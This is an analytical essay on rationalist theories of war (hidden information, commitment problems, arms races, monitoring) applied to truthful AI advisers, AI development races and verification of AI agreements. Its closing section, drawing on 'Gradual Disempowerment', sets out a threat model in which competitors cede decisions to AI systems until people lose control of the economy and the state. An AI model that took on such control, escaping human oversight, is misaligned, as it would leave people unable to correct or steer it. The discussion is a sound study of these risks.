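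This gap alone can cause a conflict. Suppose B discovers its cost only after receiving A's demand. When A asks beforehand, B's system has nothing to report, so A still knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 0.4. A again demands 0.65, and the chance of conflict is again 0.375, although nobody has lied or hidden anything. A second round of questions after B learns its cost could prevent the conflict, but only if there is time for one and A is still willing to lower its demand.

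A system could offer a forecast instead of a report, and the forecast would not have to be precise. If it established that B's cost would be between 0.1 and 0.2, A's best demand would be 0.6, which B would accept wherever its cost fell in that range. But forecasts of what leaders will do are harder to check than reports of what they have decided, and leaders could make the forecasts less reliable by delaying the decision. Resolve can also change during a crisis. A government that was ready to concede one day may refuse the next because a demand seems insulting.

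### Honest disagreement

Rivals can disagree about their chances even when neither is hiding anything. Fearon classifies such disagreements as bounded rationality, people's limited ability to reason through complicated problems. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two strictly rational people cannot keep different estimates once their rationality and estimates are common knowledge.

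Truthful AI would not remove honest disagreement, since the two sides' systems could give different but sincere forecasts. But a forecast that both sides trusted might narrow the disagreement without either having to disclose anything. Suppose rival A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, rival B puts its chance at 0.6, and conflict would do 0.1 in damage to each. Their estimates sum to 1.3, so their combined overconfidence is 0.3. That exceeds the combined damage of 0.2, so no deal can satisfy both. If each moves its estimate halfway toward a shared forecast, the overconfidence falls to 0.15 and a deal becomes possible.

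This is true of any forecast, as long as the chances it gives the two sides add up to one. The forecast doesn't have to be right to prevent this kind of failure, because two sides that share a mistaken estimate still agree on where the bargaining range lies. However, the side that the mistake hurts may want to reopen the deal when it finds out.

Rivals may also accept a shared forecast more readily than questions about their secrets. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to his own starting view. A company that thinks it is ahead will therefore expect a good forecast to persuade its rival of this, while the rival will expect the forecast to confirm its own view. This gives both a reason to commission the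 forecast, but it may also lead each to refuse concessions until the forecast arrives.

A forecast based on shared evidence cannot include facts that one side is hiding. Fearon notes that in 1904 Europeans generally expected Japan to lose to Russia, and that the British were the major exception because they had recently become Japan's allies and knew more about its army. A forecast based on what was generally known would probably have confirmed Russia's mistaken expectation that it would win.

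## Commitment problems between fully informed rivals

Even honest answers to every question cannot stop a rival from breaking a deal once it would gain by doing so. They only help the other side foresee the breach, which gives it a reason to distrust the deal from the start.

In Fearon's commitment problems, states distrust each other because the situation gives at least one of them a reason to renege. Neither side hides anything or changes its motives, and each knows that the other would like to avoid the costs of war. Fearon stresses that this kind of distrust does not come from doubt about motives. Scholars often trace suspicion between states to such doubt, either because intentions are hard to read or because they may change.

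He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave him alone than meet him in a gunfight. Both would gain from a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the other to keep it. In many repeated games, players keep each other honest through tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating. That doesn't work here, because a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't retaliate.

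The problem would be much easier if each gunslinger wanted to shoot only when he expected the other to. Fearon thinks two states in that position could simply talk. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe how fear can still spread between such states if each suspects a small chance that the other is bent on attack. States that have little to lose from fighting then attack as a precaution, which gives more cautious states a reason to do the same. This process depends on doubt about motives, so trusted answers about motives could in principle prevent it, but they wouldn't help the gunslingers, who already know each other's motives.

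### The advantage of striking first

States face the gunslingers' problem when an attacker has better odds than a defender. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and ps its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share x is greater than pf − cA, and B will keep it only if x is less than ps + cB. A self-enforcing agreement, one that each side prefers to keep at every moment without anyone to compel it, must therefore satisfy

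pf − cA < x < ps + cB.

No such agreement exists when pf − ps > cA + cB.

In the earlier $100 example, each person had an even chance of winning and paid $20 to fight. Suppose instead that whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. Attacking first is then worth $40, so both people will keep a split only if each gets between $40 and $60, rather than between $30 and $70. If the first attacker wins 75 percent of the time, each person needs at least $55 to stay peaceful, and no split works because together they need $110.

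Both would still prefer some deals to a fight. If A attacks first, A expects $55 and B expects $5, so both would do better with a deal that gives A $75 and B $25. But B could then get $55 by attacking first, and this problem remains even though both people understand it.

The commitment problem arises only when attacking improves a state's odds of winning. If attacking only reduces a state's losses compared with defending, fewer deals are possible, but Fearon finds no commitment problem. Some offensive weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely. States that care most about survival may then find war less attractive, which widens the range of possible deals.

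Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out every stable deal. The leaders who believed so strongly in striking first in 1914 had been at peace with the same weapons until July of that year. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of stable deals, which makes other problems, such as hidden resolve, harder to overcome.

### A rival that is growing stronger

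Fearon considers preventive attacks more common. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way.

In Fearon's model, A and B divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a territory. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts the demand or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. Both sides multiply the value of a benefit by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period they wait for it, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ). A's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period, rises to p2 in the second, and stays there.

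Once A has become stronger, it will demand as much as B would concede to avoid a war, which is x2 = p2 + cB(1 − δ). B can see this from the start. The most that A can offer in the first period is the entire benefit, so waiting is worth at most 1 + δ(1 − x2)/(1 − δ) to B. Attacking immediately is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB. Attacking is therefore the better choice whenever

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

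Suppose δ is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.6. A war would cost B 2, twice the benefit from one period. The left side of the condition is then 0.14 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. B expects 6 − 2 = 4 from war. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period and 0.2 in each later one, which is worth 2.8 in total.

A also suffers from this outcome. It expects 4 minus its own costs, but each side would get 5 if A could bind itself to an even split forever. B has no reason to believe a promise to split evenly, because from the second period on, A could take 0.8 each time instead of 0.5.

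In the model, B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, even though it does not expect A to attack it later. Fearon gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but by seizing its neighbors' oil it could have gained great bargaining power over oil-importing countries. Whatever Saddam Hussein intended, less competition among sellers would have raised prices. B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, A's growing strength would bring A no extra bargaining power, and B would have no reason to attack in the first period.

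Fearon sees some of this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. To avoid an attack, Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it, so Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. This problem made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way.

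### How large a shift a deal can survive

Powell found a more general condition that covers all of Fearon's cases. Let V be the value of the whole stream of benefits from period t onward, and let MA(t) and MB(t) be what A and B could each secure by force from that period on. A is the side growing stronger. The most that A can credibly offer B is everything today, plus whatever will remain tomorrow after A has taken what it could then secure by force. If B can get more than this by fighting now, no deal will hold. This happens when

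δMA(t + 1) − MA(t) > V − [MA(t) + MB(t)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, meaning the value left over if each side received what it could win by force. A deal fails when A's power grows by more than that surplus in one period.

The condition becomes simpler when war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits and both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1. If A's chance of winning rises by Δ, peace fails when

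Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose d is 0.1 and A's chance of winning is now 0.4. B can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the benefit per period by attacking now. If A's chance is about to rise to 0.5, A will later be able to secure 0.45 by force. That leaves up to 0.55 for B, slightly more than B expects from attacking, so B can tolerate the rise. If A's chance is about to rise to 0.6, A will be able to secure 0.54 and B can keep no more than 0.46, so B attacks. The largest rise B can tolerate is about 0.11.

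The speed of A's rise matters when the two sides are less patient, because A can compensate B while A's power is still growing. If δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 after one period, B can have the whole benefit for one period and 0.46 in each later period. B's discounted average is then 0.514 per period, so it still prefers war. If A's chance instead rises to 0.5 after one period and 0.6 after two, B can have the whole benefit for two periods. Its average is then about 0.563, and it prefers peace.

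Fearon's formula makes peace look much more fragile than Powell's does, mainly because Fearon treats the harm from war as a one-time loss. When δ is close to 1, that loss matters very little next to an endless stream of benefits. His (1 − δ)² is then close to zero, so almost any rise in A's power justifies an attack. In Powell's version, war does lasting damage, so more patient states give more weight to the damage as well as to the prize. A short war that left a territory intact would be closer to Fearon's version, and one that permanently ruined its industry would be closer to Powell's.

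It also matters who sets the terms. B can tolerate A's rise from 0.4 to 0.5 only if B keeps nearly all of what the two sides save by not fighting. If A could dictate terms once it was stronger, as it does in Fearon's model, B would get only 0.45 per period, and a patient B would attack at once. Even a small shift can therefore be dangerous if the rising side will also have more bargaining power in later negotiations.

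Powell's condition also explains the danger of first-strike advantages. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival a chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If A wins with probability p + f when it attacks and p − f when B attacks, no stable deal exists when 2f(1 − d) > d. With d at 0.1, this rules out a stable deal once the gap between those two probabilities exceeds about 11 percentage points, the same limit as before.

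### Concessions that make a rival stronger

Fearon's third case arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. A state may be willing to give up territory to avoid a war, but losing it may put its rival in a position to demand more. In 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defense of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared Stalin would use the islands to press for further concessions. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wanted to avoid it. The obstacle in such a dispute is that the stronger side cannot credibly promise to stop making demands, though the stakes can appear to be indivisible.

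Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. In one version of their example, B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the territory, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If B starts with a share of 0.1, its chance of winning is 0.54, so it expects 0.44 from war and prefers that to keeping its share.

If B could promise to stay peaceful, both sides would prefer any share for B between 0.44 and 0.64 to fighting. But each concession raises B's chance of winning, and B will not be content until it holds about 0.67. A would rather fight than give up more than 0.64, so no stable deal exists. If B started with 0.2 instead, A would concede up to 0.68, and the two could settle.

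A can escape the trap if B can make short-term promises. Fearon showed in 1996 that A can then keep the peace one period at a time by making small concessions, as long as B's power grows smoothly with its territory. Suppose δ is 0.9, the benefit recurs in every period, and the other numbers stay the same. A raises B's share from 0.10 to about 0.19, then to 0.27, and so on toward a final share of about 0.82. B never attacks, because at each step it does as well by waiting for the next slice as by fighting, but A eventually loses most of the territory.

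This does not work if one small concession makes B much stronger. Ceding a mountain pass or a river crossing may have this effect, so A may prefer to fight first. In Fearon's version, even a small jump in power can start a war between very patient states. Powell shows that when war does lasting damage and the dissatisfied state cannot dictate the terms, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war, which is again about 0.11 when d is 0.1.

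### Giving up some strength

A rising state can limit its own growth instead of making a promise, for example by transferring some of the sources of its new strength to its rival. In Powell's example, if A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.4 to 0.6, B attacks and A expects only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 per period. If A gives up enough strength to hold the rise to 0.5, B can accept peace and A can secure at least 0.45, which is more than it would get if B attacked.

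Fearon sees this kind of transfer in the old European practice of "compensation". When one great power gained territory, the others expected it to let them make matching gains, and sometimes it did. The transfer works only if A can't take the assets back or quietly rebuild what it gave away, because otherwise B is again depending on a promise.

### Arming when nothing is hidden

Fully informed rivals can also waste a great deal without going to war. In a simple model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, two states openly choose how much to arm and then bargain. They never fight, but both spend on weapons because the stronger side gets a larger share. This is one answer to Coe and Vaynman's puzzle about arming.

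Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models two equal states whose weapons accumulate over time. In each period, each state can pay for one more weapon, then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender, and loses otherwise.

If conquest is valuable enough, the states arm until neither could win by building one more weapon while the other built none. When an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to win, they stop at one weapon each, because one more would give only a two-to-one advantage. They stop at two weapons each when the required advantage is two-to-one, and at three when it is 1.5-to-one. As the required advantage approaches one-to-one, the number at which they stop grows without limit, and when any lead or even equality is enough to win, they never stop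 building. A race in which a small lead brought a decisive advantage would be close to this last case.

Suppose m is 1.5, δ is 0.9, and a weapon costs half of a state's income in one period. Building three weapons then costs each state about 14 percent of the discounted value of its income, and neither gains an advantage over the other. Both would be better off with no weapons. But if neither had any, either could build one and conquer the other. Each state arms because it knows the other would conquer it if it didn't.

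Fearon points out that this undermines a standard argument for arms control. In many models, arming is a repeated game in which each side punishes cheating by arming again, which assumes the victim survives to do so. When a cheater can use its new weapons to conquer its rival, no agreement to keep arms below the stable level will hold. He sees more promise in monitoring arrangements, since the less a state can build before its rival notices, the fewer weapons the two need for stability. Negotiations can also help states cut their arms together if conditions later make a lower level stable.

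States can even choose to fight at the start to avoid the cost of an expected race. In one of Fearon's examples, each extra weapon raises the chance of winning gradually, and the two states stop at three weapons each. If a numerical advantage counted for more, they would have to build six each to reach stability. They would rather fight immediately at even odds, even though both would gain if they could commit to fewer weapons.

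Powell describes a related problem that does not require a shift in power. Deterring a rival year after year may cost more than trying to eliminate it. If two very patient states together spend a larger fraction of their resources on arms than war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war. For example, if war would destroy 10 percent of their resources (d = 0.1), at least one would prefer war to spending a combined 12 percent on arms forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

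Still, an arms race may be unlikely to end in war. In Fearon's model, a build-up between two equal states creates no risk of war by itself, but a state that fails to keep up invites attack. He also considers a race between a state that wants territory and one that wants only security. Across five sets of assumptions, the chance of war was between about 0.2 and 1.5 percent. In most cases, the state that wanted only security armed and the other gave up.

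### Laboratory tests

Researchers can rarely separate commitment problems from hidden information in historical cases, because most wars involve both. In an experiment, they can control what the players know and whether the players' bargaining strength will change.

People who expect to meet again often cooperate more, but when bargaining strength is shifting, a longer future also raises the value of locking in an advantage now. Fearon's formula shows this effect. If A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and war costs B 2, B accepts peace when δ is 0.8 but attacks when δ is 0.9. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the prediction by having participants bargain over a resource for money and varying the chance that bargaining would continue. When bargaining strength shifted, a longer expected future led to costly breakdowns.

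*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) bears more directly on truthful AI because it separated the effects of commitment problems and private information. A commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was shifting, however, the rate of conflict did not differ significantly between players who had private information and players who did not. This does not prove that private information had no effect, but it suggests that making everything known may prevent few conflicts while one side is growing stronger.

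Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found in a laboratory experiment that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising side made a large enough first offer. Both conditions fit the theory, because higher costs increase what the two sides jointly gain from peace, and the declining side can accept a generous payment now without relying on promises about the future. But laboratory stakes are tiny, and a rising government may not be able to pay enough in advance to make up for its rival's permanent loss of power.

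### Is "commitment problem" only a label?

A skeptic could object that "commitment problem" is a catch-all label. No world government enforces agreements between states, so after any war it is easy to say that the states could not commit. Powell acknowledges that if the inability to commit led to war in a different way each time, the concept would have no theoretical value. Fearon also accepts that a constant feature of world politics cannot explain why some disputes end in war and others don't.

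Powell answers that a few mechanisms cover many cases. His condition applies to all three of Fearon's examples and to models of coups and civil wars. Civil wars are a useful test because ignorance doesn't explain the longest ones well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows a good deal about the other's strength and resolve. But a temporarily weak government that promises rebels a permanent share of power may want to break that promise once it recovers, and the rebels can see this.

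The same logic can apply to rival factions inside a government. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. If the state acted as one body, it should accept any share above 0.54, and its rival should be willing to offer up to 0.64. But suppose the ruling faction keeps 80 percent of whatever the state gets if it stays in power, and 20 percent if it loses power. If its chance of staying in power is 50 percent after a settlement and 90 percent after a victory, it will refuse any share below about 0.80, which is more than the rival will offer. The other faction would gain by promising to look after the current rulers if they settled and later lost power, but the rulers cannot enforce that promise.

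The condition answers the objection only if researchers can predict how large and fast a power shift will be and how much a conflict would destroy. Those quantities are hard to measure, and a historian who already knows that a war happened can easily find a shift large enough to explain it. Powell also needs a separate mechanism for the cost of deterrence, so he doesn't reduce every commitment problem to one formula.

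Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also object, in *The Armed Peace*, that the power-shift explanation is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the models above, war solves it by assumption, since the winner takes everything and the loser can never challenge it again. After many real wars, both sides survive and the loser may recover. The same question applies to an AI race. Racing now to prevent a rival's future gains makes sense only if the lead will last. If the rival can catch up a year later, both sides will face the original problem again.

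## When accurate information makes a race worse

In the earlier examples of shifting power, both sides knew how large the shift would be. A real government usually has to guess how much stronger its rival will become, and sometimes this uncertainty keeps it from attacking.

### Rivals that would fight if they knew

Suppose again that war would destroy a tenth of all future benefits (d = 0.1) and that both sides are very patient. B can then tolerate a rise of up to about 0.11 in A's chance of winning. A's chance is now 0.4, and B thinks it will rise by 0.05 with probability 0.8 and by 0.3 with probability 0.2. The average rise is 0.1, so B waits. Attacking now would give B 0.54 of the benefit per period. Waiting would give B up to 0.595 if the rise is small and up to 0.37 if it is large, for an average of up to 0.55.

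Now suppose a truthful AI tells B that the rise will be 0.3. B would get 0.54 by attacking and 0.37 by waiting, so it attacks. If the rise were 0.05, the AI would reassure B, but B was going to wait anyway. Accurate information therefore raises the chance of war from zero to 20 percent. B still wants the information because it raises B's expected share from 0.55 to 0.584, while A's falls from 0.45 to 0.396.

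The effect reverses if B starts out slightly more pessimistic. If B puts the chance of a large rise at 30 percent, the average rise is 0.125, and B attacks if it learns nothing more. A truthful answer about the rise would then prevent the war 70 percent of the time. Whether the truth helps depends on what B would have done without it, and in this example a small change in B's fears is enough to change whether B attacks.

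A may not be able to keep B ignorant, either. If A expects only a small rise, it may want to prove that, so B could take silence as a sign that A expects a large one.

Powell argues that most models of hidden information leave out this danger because they assume that fully informed states never fight. That assumption implies that a satisfied state will always concede enough to a dissatisfied one to avoid war, however much that takes. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of the prize, A expects 0.81 of the original prize from war, so B can satisfy A by conceding that much. B keeps 0.19, which is better than the 0.09 it could expect from war.

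He thinks this gives a strange account of how Britain came to fight Germany in 1939. At first, the British were very unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was willing to believe that Germany might go on expanding eastward, but he warned against rushing to that conclusion. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy Hitler. If hidden information had caused the war, it would have started because they mistakenly offered him too little. Instead, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly sure that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

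Powell concludes that Britain and Germany would apparently have fought even if neither had been uncertain about the other. War between two such states becomes more likely as they learn more. Britain might still have been better off knowing sooner, just as B gains from the truth in the example.

Another reading is that the war resulted from Germany's uncertainty about whether Britain would fight. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had some reason to think it would back down over Poland. If so, a British warning that he believed might have prevented the war. Powell accepts that this reading fits the events of summer and fall 1939, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans of summer 1940 this way.

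### Racing harder when the contest is close

A party that learns the truth may respond by racing harder instead of attacking. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can each build AI faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

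If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The enmity e is how much a team minds losing. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose e is 0.5 and two teams both know that one leads by 0.3 in capability. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the other team would have to drop its own below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it doesn't try. The leader stays ahead, but with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader would take no risk.

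When capabilities are public, then, the danger comes from close contests. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which cut corners to make up for their weakness. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
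|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The table only partly supports Armstrong and colleagues' warning that the danger grows as teams know more. Ignorance is safest in every row, but it requires teams not to know even their own capabilities. An AI company that constantly tests its own models is closer to the next column, where teams know their own capabilities but not their rivals'. Learning about its rivals can then make the race either safer or more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also note that openness can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

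*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, a state whose score is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where the added parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50.

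In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. If luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains little even in a close contest, so openness makes the race safer overall. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.1 still loses 35 percent of the time, so a race can pass the threshold without being extremely decisive.

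The added danger from openness can also be small. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the new model gives the same results as the old one. Under the old formulas, the chance of disaster at these settings is about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961, when the United States learned that this belief was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its buildup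 came after it learned that it was ahead.

In the same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. President Eisenhower had not made the speed of the American satellite program a priority. After the launch showed how far the Soviets had come, he sped it up, and the first American satellite followed about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as public knowledge intensifying a close race. But the two cases are hard to separate because they involve the same rivals, the same months and closely related rockets.

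Nobody knows how decisive a race to build advanced AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to become more decisive as research nears its goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and it soon invested heavily in the project. If AI follows this pattern, sharing capabilities would help early on and become more dangerous later. A truthful forecast of how much a small lead matters could also change behavior. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress adds to the danger, so correcting it should make rivals more careful.

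In both models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot negotiate or respond to what the other does. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because each side can make its restraint depend on the other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other over time, and it is easier for both to hold back when they can immediately see a rival's progress.

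### Answers that expose weaknesses

Honest answers can also help a rival win. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access needed to detect cheating also reveals other things. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain the rarity because, as they point out, a state can usually make cheating detectable by giving the other side enough access to its territory.

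In their model, B promises not to arm in exchange for better terms from A. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs B 0.05 and has a 10 percent chance of working in each period. Success would be worth 4 to B and continued compliance 1, both compared with having no deal. B multiplies the next period's payoffs by 0.9. B will then comply only if A can detect at least 27 percent of failed attempts. If spies and satellites detect only 10 percent, the deal needs inspectors.

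But in the earlier example, B would rather fight than allow inspections that would raise A's chance of winning a war by more than 0.11. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection catches enough cheating without giving A too large an advantage.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The resulting doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. The great powers had more success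 limiting large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the trade-off affected the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

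Arms control has become rarer still. According to Uppsala University (2026), states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

Daley applies the argument to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a data center has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

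Better monitoring technology can make agreement less likely. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that satellites and AI can make it easier both to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage from the same data. Daley adds that a state deciding what to share must consider what future systems could infer from stored records. If the state shares less because it fears what they could reveal, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access.

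### Narrow answers and systems that forget

A truthful AI might avoid this trade-off by examining B's records, telling A only whether any training run had exceeded the agreed limit, and then erasing what it had seen. A human inspector could promise to keep everything else secret, but nobody can check what an inspector remembers.

*Conditional Recall* examines how a credible commitment to forget would change negotiations. Its thought experiment is a pill that erases chosen memories. Others can see someone take it, so they know the person has forgotten. In one example, two countries each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate a settlement based on what they saw, then forget the details, so neither country can use the other's secrets in a surprise attack.

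The party that forgets can also gain. In another example from the paper, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days without knowing how much the customer would pay. If the shopkeeper will remember the first sale, the customer may refuse a good offer to avoid a higher price the next day, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who forgets the customer earns 0.50, because the customer no longer has a reason to hold back. A state might get more honest answers from a rival if the rival knew the state could not use them later.

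AI systems could do something like this in practice. A copy of a model could run inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. Outsiders can check which program is running, and the program can delete its data when it finishes. *Conditional Recall* acknowledges that researchers have broken such protections, for example by timing operations or tracking which parts of memory a program uses. An intelligence agency with physical control of the machine would have a strong reason to try to break them too.

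Even with perfect forgetting, the answer remains and can reveal information. If the generals expect to split a territory evenly but agree to give A 70 percent, A learns that B is weaker than A had thought. Repeated questions can reveal much more. In the example of hidden resolve, B's cost of conflict was between 0 and 0.4, and five yes-or-no questions could narrow it to a range 0.0125 wide.

Daley thinks any monitoring system should let the inspected side verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. He thinks nobody has shown that this could work for AI computing against a hostile state, and he notes that no such safeguard can limit what spies learn elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* is somewhat more hopeful. It argues that near-term research and policy changes could reduce the cost of verifying AI agreements and the security concerns it raises.

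The choice of question matters as much as the secrecy around it. A truthful yes to "Are you complying with the limit?" reassures A that B is keeping its promise. The question "Will your power rise by more than 0.11?" is just as narrow, but in the example of shifting power a truthful yes would start a war, and forgetting the evidence behind that answer would not prevent it.

### Informed advisers

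Some of the games in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, a paper from October 2026, support the case for selective answers. In these games, an AI advises a defender who faces an attacker. One game has four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects who wins in two of them, and only the attacker's does in the other two. Without advice, each side wins half the time. If the AI publicly identifies every situation, each side always wins the two it controls, so the defender still wins half the time. But if the AI identifies only the situations the defender controls, the defender wins 75 percent of the time.

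The AI can do this because some of its information helps only the defender. The paper's main theorem covers a wide class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the best strategy may be too hard for either side to compute. The AI announces enough for the defender to find its best strategy in every game. Once the attacker knows that strategy, its own best strategy is much easier to compute, so the attacker can find it in every game too. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, and that the AI cannot message the defender privately. The advice makes a difference only if the attacker could not have solved all the games alone.

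A private message can also leave its recipient worse off. In another game, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations is the real one, or decline to guess. It loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without an AI it declines. The attacker plays its best response to that, and the defender gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the answer, it always guesses correctly. The attacker never learns the answer, but it knows that the defender has an informed adviser, so it switches to a different attack and the defender gets only 2. Guessing correctly is still the defender's best choice, because declining would bring only 1 against the new attack.

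The losses are larger in the game mentioned earlier, where the AI's silence reveals that a defender is weak. Strong and weak defenders are equally likely. Without the AI, the attacker makes a minor attack, and either kind of defender gets a payoff of 2. With the AI, strong defenders escape attack and get 3, but weak ones suffer a major attack and get −10. The defenders' average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5.

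These results show that an honest, competent adviser can make its user worse off, but not how often that would happen. The payoffs are invented, and much of the loss in the last game comes from assuming that a major attack on a weak defender is so destructive. In both games where the defender loses, the attacker knows about the AI, and the AI cannot commit in advance to staying silent. Such a commitment would have prevented the loss.

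## The race to delegate decisions to AI

An AI adviser leaves the final choice to its user, but a company or government under pressure from rivals may let an AI system make the choice, because waiting for a person takes time. If its rivals do the same, they may all end up with less control than they wanted and no lasting advantage over each other.

### Why competitors give up control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy and the state in this way without any AI system seizing power. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be less competitive than one that didn't. AI labor is also easier to expand, since a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the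 computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. And employers must pay social contributions and meet safety standards for human staff, but face few similar costs for AI.

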